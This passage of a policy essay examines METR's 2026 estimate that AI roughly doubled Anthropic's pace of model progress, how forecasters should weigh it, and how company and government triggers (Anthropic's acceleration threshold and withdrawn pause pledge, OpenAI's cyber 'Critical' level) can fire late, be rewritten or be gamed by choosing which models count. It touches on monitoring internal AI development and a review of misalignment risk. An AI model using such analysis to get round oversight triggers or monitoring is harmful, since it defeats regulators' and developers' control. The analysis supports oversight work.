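The definition soon proved useful. In October, Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had claimed a few months earlier with another model. The figure is well above four, but it came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Without a definition, someone could easily have announced that the fourfold test had been passed.

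AI can also greatly speed up individual employees' work while speeding up the company's model development only modestly. Suppose half the time it takes to develop a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on training runs that take as long as before. Development then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast.

### What METR found at Anthropic

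METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which changed many forecasts in November, is the obvious case to test against these criteria. It was published on 5 November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

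The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It also draws on other evidence and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period.

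The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty varies produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of METR's staff favored "about twice", but some disagreed.

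The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have accelerated as much. This is probably the most important restriction for TED-AI, because forecasters disagree most about what AI will be able to do in the messy parts of a job.

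METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster. Earlier in the year, forecastingaifutures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had suggested that the Mythos Preview model might have used more compute than the trend, which would have made its jump in scores temporary. METR had internal data that outsiders lacked, so its answer deserves more weight. Other explanations remain:

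- Factors other than AI probably did much to start the acceleration in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.
- Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, or its earlier scores too low, so that a normal rate now looks fast.
- Benchmarks may exaggerate real improvement because they favour work that is easy to check.

Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration comes from AI, which METR guesses is about 80%.

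When METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, making the 1.9 figure too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Public data suggest a third explanation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. If Anthropic benefited from this change later than its rivals, some of its acceleration was catching up. That would fit METR's worry about a slow early period, but not explain why the newest models continued the faster trend.

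### Testing the report against the criteria

The report does fairly well on the criterion that the evidence be named beforehand. Anthropic had already set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and METR measured something close to that.

Its likelihood ratio is harder to judge. Suppose a sceptic at 5% thinks AI will speed up easily graded work for years before it masters the rest. He might have put the chance of METR reporting a doubling at 80% if TED-AI was coming before 2028, and 50% if it was not. His ratio is 1.6, so the report moves him to 8%. Another sceptic, also at 5%, expected no large acceleration unless TED-AI was near, and put the same two chances at 60% and 10%. Her ratio is 6, so she moves to 24%, which is over the 20% threshold. These figures are assumed, but they show how two reasonable people could read the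 same report and support opposite policies.

One reason to use a higher ratio is that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. A finding that surprises the researchers who make it is less likely to be a false alarm than one they had hoped for.

The ratio applies only to forecasts made before 5 November. The AI Futures range of 35-65% already reflects the report, so an official who raises the range because of METR's findings would be counting them twice.

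The report is weakest on how easily readers can check it. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on them, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap and worsen the risks that concern METR.

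His argument would not apply to showing officials the evidence in confidence, and thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

Outsiders can check part of the conclusion using public data. Epoch AI tested four public measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. But the released models alone could still fit a single jump with Mythos, followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace. The case for a lasting change depends on unreleased models, whose scores outsiders cannot reproduce. According to Brinsa, METR didn't ask to try these models and worked from records and interviews. If Anthropic releases them, independent testers will be able to compare their results with the internal scores.

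Other public evidence is weaker. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cited an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff were producing to argue that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. A better public test may be whether discoveries are coming faster. In August, METR published a note in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush look for this in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

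The report came almost 14 months before the end of 2027, which is early enough for most measures a government might consider, though not for a treaty that takes two years to negotiate. But the report covers only one company. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but a target date does not show how fast its research is moving now.

So the report is serious evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up but weaker evidence that TED-AI is near. An official with a 5% threshold for acting hardly needed the report, while one with a 60% threshold should want a version she can examine and a measure of how much faster AI is improving at messy work.

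### Triggers that companies set for themselves

Evidence leads to action only if someone has agreed to act on it. A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that commits someone to a stated action. AI companies have adopted several, and three of these triggers have now been tested in practice.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is "dramatic acceleration", the point at which its AI produces two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

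METR thought Anthropic had stated this too firmly. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

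Part of the disagreement may be over whether the threshold counts the total increase in Anthropic's pace of progress or only the part caused by AI. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold on the first reading but not the second. On METR's high figure of 3 times, the same 80% share would put AI's effect at 2.6 times, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold on either reading.

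McCandlish, who oversees the policy as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, did not say on 5 November whether the company had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of Anthropic's progress, its position under the policy and new security measures. Until Anthropic declares its position, outsiders cannot tell whether the trigger has led to the action tied to it. That action was never a pause, so even an immediate declaration would not have slowed development.

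Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rival companies at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company argued that a halt by one developer would change who leads without achieving anything wider. That may be true, and no probability of danger, however high, would justify a pause that achieves nothing. But if every company waits for the others, none will go first, and verifying a pause requires someone with the power to check.

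OpenAI's trigger for cybersecurity led to more action. Its Preparedness Framework, as published in 2025, requires safeguards both during development and before release for a model at the "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach this level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, it said Astra had reached the level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began to release a restricted version.

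| Trigger | Action it named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | Better protection against theft, and monitoring of internal AI development | Anthropic judged in August that it had not crossed the threshold, and promised in November to report again |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic withdrew the pledge |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Safeguards during development and before release | OpenAI paused some work, restricted access and released the model |

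OpenAI acted before it was certain, as a trigger for a dangerous capability should require. But it also set the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it and decided which safeguards were good enough. It had not promised to keep a "Critical" model unreleased.

### How triggers fail

A trigger can fire too late if nobody measures the right thing in time. METR's doubt about the July models became public 113 days after the date it concerned. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in more than seven months. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had less confidence in its own assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. A test on which a model already gets nearly full marks can't show that the next model is much better.

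Discretion causes a different problem because the company that would have to act is usually the one interpreting the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

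Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes since the previous report. Such a change can be an improvement, and METR's complaint in May was a good reason to make one. But a threshold is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it when close to reaching it, so a regulator should at least require the company to also publish results under the old wording.

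A company could game a trigger without falsifying data by choosing which models to count. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A trigger set at 1.8 would have fired only if those models were counted. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its models to get a lower figure, but a company under a binding trigger would have a motive to. The rule should state which models count, and counting a model from the date staff first use it is better than counting it from its release.

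A more sensitive trigger causes more false alarms. Suppose evaluators' estimates of the speed-up have a standard error of 0.4, and a government wants to act when the true speed-up reaches 2. If it sets the trigger at 2, evaluators will miss a true speed-up of 2 half the time. To catch it 90% of the time, the government would have to lower the trigger to about 1.5. But then a company whose true speed-up is only 1.3 would set it off about a third of the time.

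Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the government acts only when a second, independent test with the same error rate is also positive, that chance falls to 3%. But requiring two positive results also misses more real cases. If each test detects 80% of them, both will detect only 64%.

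A government can reduce this conflict by tying different actions to different levels. If the estimate is 1.5, the government could require a company to admit evaluators and report monthly, which does little harm if the alarm proves false. If a confirmed estimate is 2, it could require the company to meet a security standard before training a larger model. A pause would require much stronger evidence.

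### Who could act at the end of 2026

A government trigger needs someone with legal power to obtain the evidence and order the response. At the end of 2026, several bodies have part of this power.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a company's own triggers enforceable. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state could penalize it for ignoring its pause pledge but not for openly withdrawing it. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier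 developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has stronger powers over the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It is much less clear how far these powers reach when a company uses a model only inside its American offices, which is where METR found the acceleration.

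Congress can subpoena documents and pass laws, but the White House accord on evaluators is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and has no power of its own to stop a training run. None of these arrangements requires a company to slow down when AI speeds up its research by a given amount.

A law that did so would have to settle the points that the companies' triggers left open. It might read as follows:

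A company must tell the regulator within seven days if evaluators with access to its unpublished results judge it more likely than not that AI has at least doubled the pace of the company's research compared with 2024. The company may not begin a larger training run until the regulator confirms that the company's models meet the security standard. The evaluators will count every model that staff have used for more than two weeks.

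Even this leaves room for dispute, such as over how to estimate the pace of research without AI. Under METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the odds of passing a threshold of 2 would be close to even, so the outcome would depend on the words "more likely than not". Such a close judgment also makes the evaluators' independence important. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although it made no redactions, and that METR expects different terms in future. A law should remove any such veto.

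### When to relax a measure

An official should state at the start what evidence would lead her to weaken or end a measure. If the highest credible estimate is 65% and the threshold is 20%, she needs evidence of 7.4 to 1 against TED-AI to bring the estimate down to the threshold. If the warning sign did not appear, that would be evidence of 4 to 1, which would lower the estimate only to 32%. If a second, independent sign of the same strength also did not appear, the estimate would fall to 10%.

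The absence of TED-AI partway through a forecast period is weaker evidence against its arrival by the end of that period than it looks. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year. If it has not arrived by the end of June, she should still give it a 48% chance of arriving in the rest of the year, and that chance would not fall below 20% until mid-November. By then the official needs a forecast for 2028, because TED-AI would be just as dangerous if it arrived a month after the end of 2027.

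A successful measure makes quiet months even less informative. Suppose that, if the danger is real, TED-AI is certain to arrive within a year without a slowdown but has only a 10% chance of arriving with one. Under the slowdown, a year without TED-AI then has a 90% probability if the danger is real and 100% if it is not, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. She should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the measure. It would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year if evaluators found that AI was still failing at messy work despite unrestricted use inside the companies, or that Anthropic's unreleased models scored far lower on independent tests than on its own.

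She may also relax a measure without changing her forecast. If better security and monitoring reduce the loss TED-AI would cause from £100 billion to £50 billion, the threshold for the £10 billion measure rises from 20% to 40%. Someone whose forecast stays at 35% would then stop supporting it.

The forecast probability for ending a measure should usually be lower than the one for starting it. If both are 20% and the pooled forecast moves from 21% to 19% and back to 22%, the government would start, cancel and restart the same programme, and companies would learn to wait out each change. Ending the programme only when the forecast falls below 10% avoids this, but the government would sometimes keep it too long. An expiry date reduces that risk if parliament reviews the evidence before it votes on renewal.
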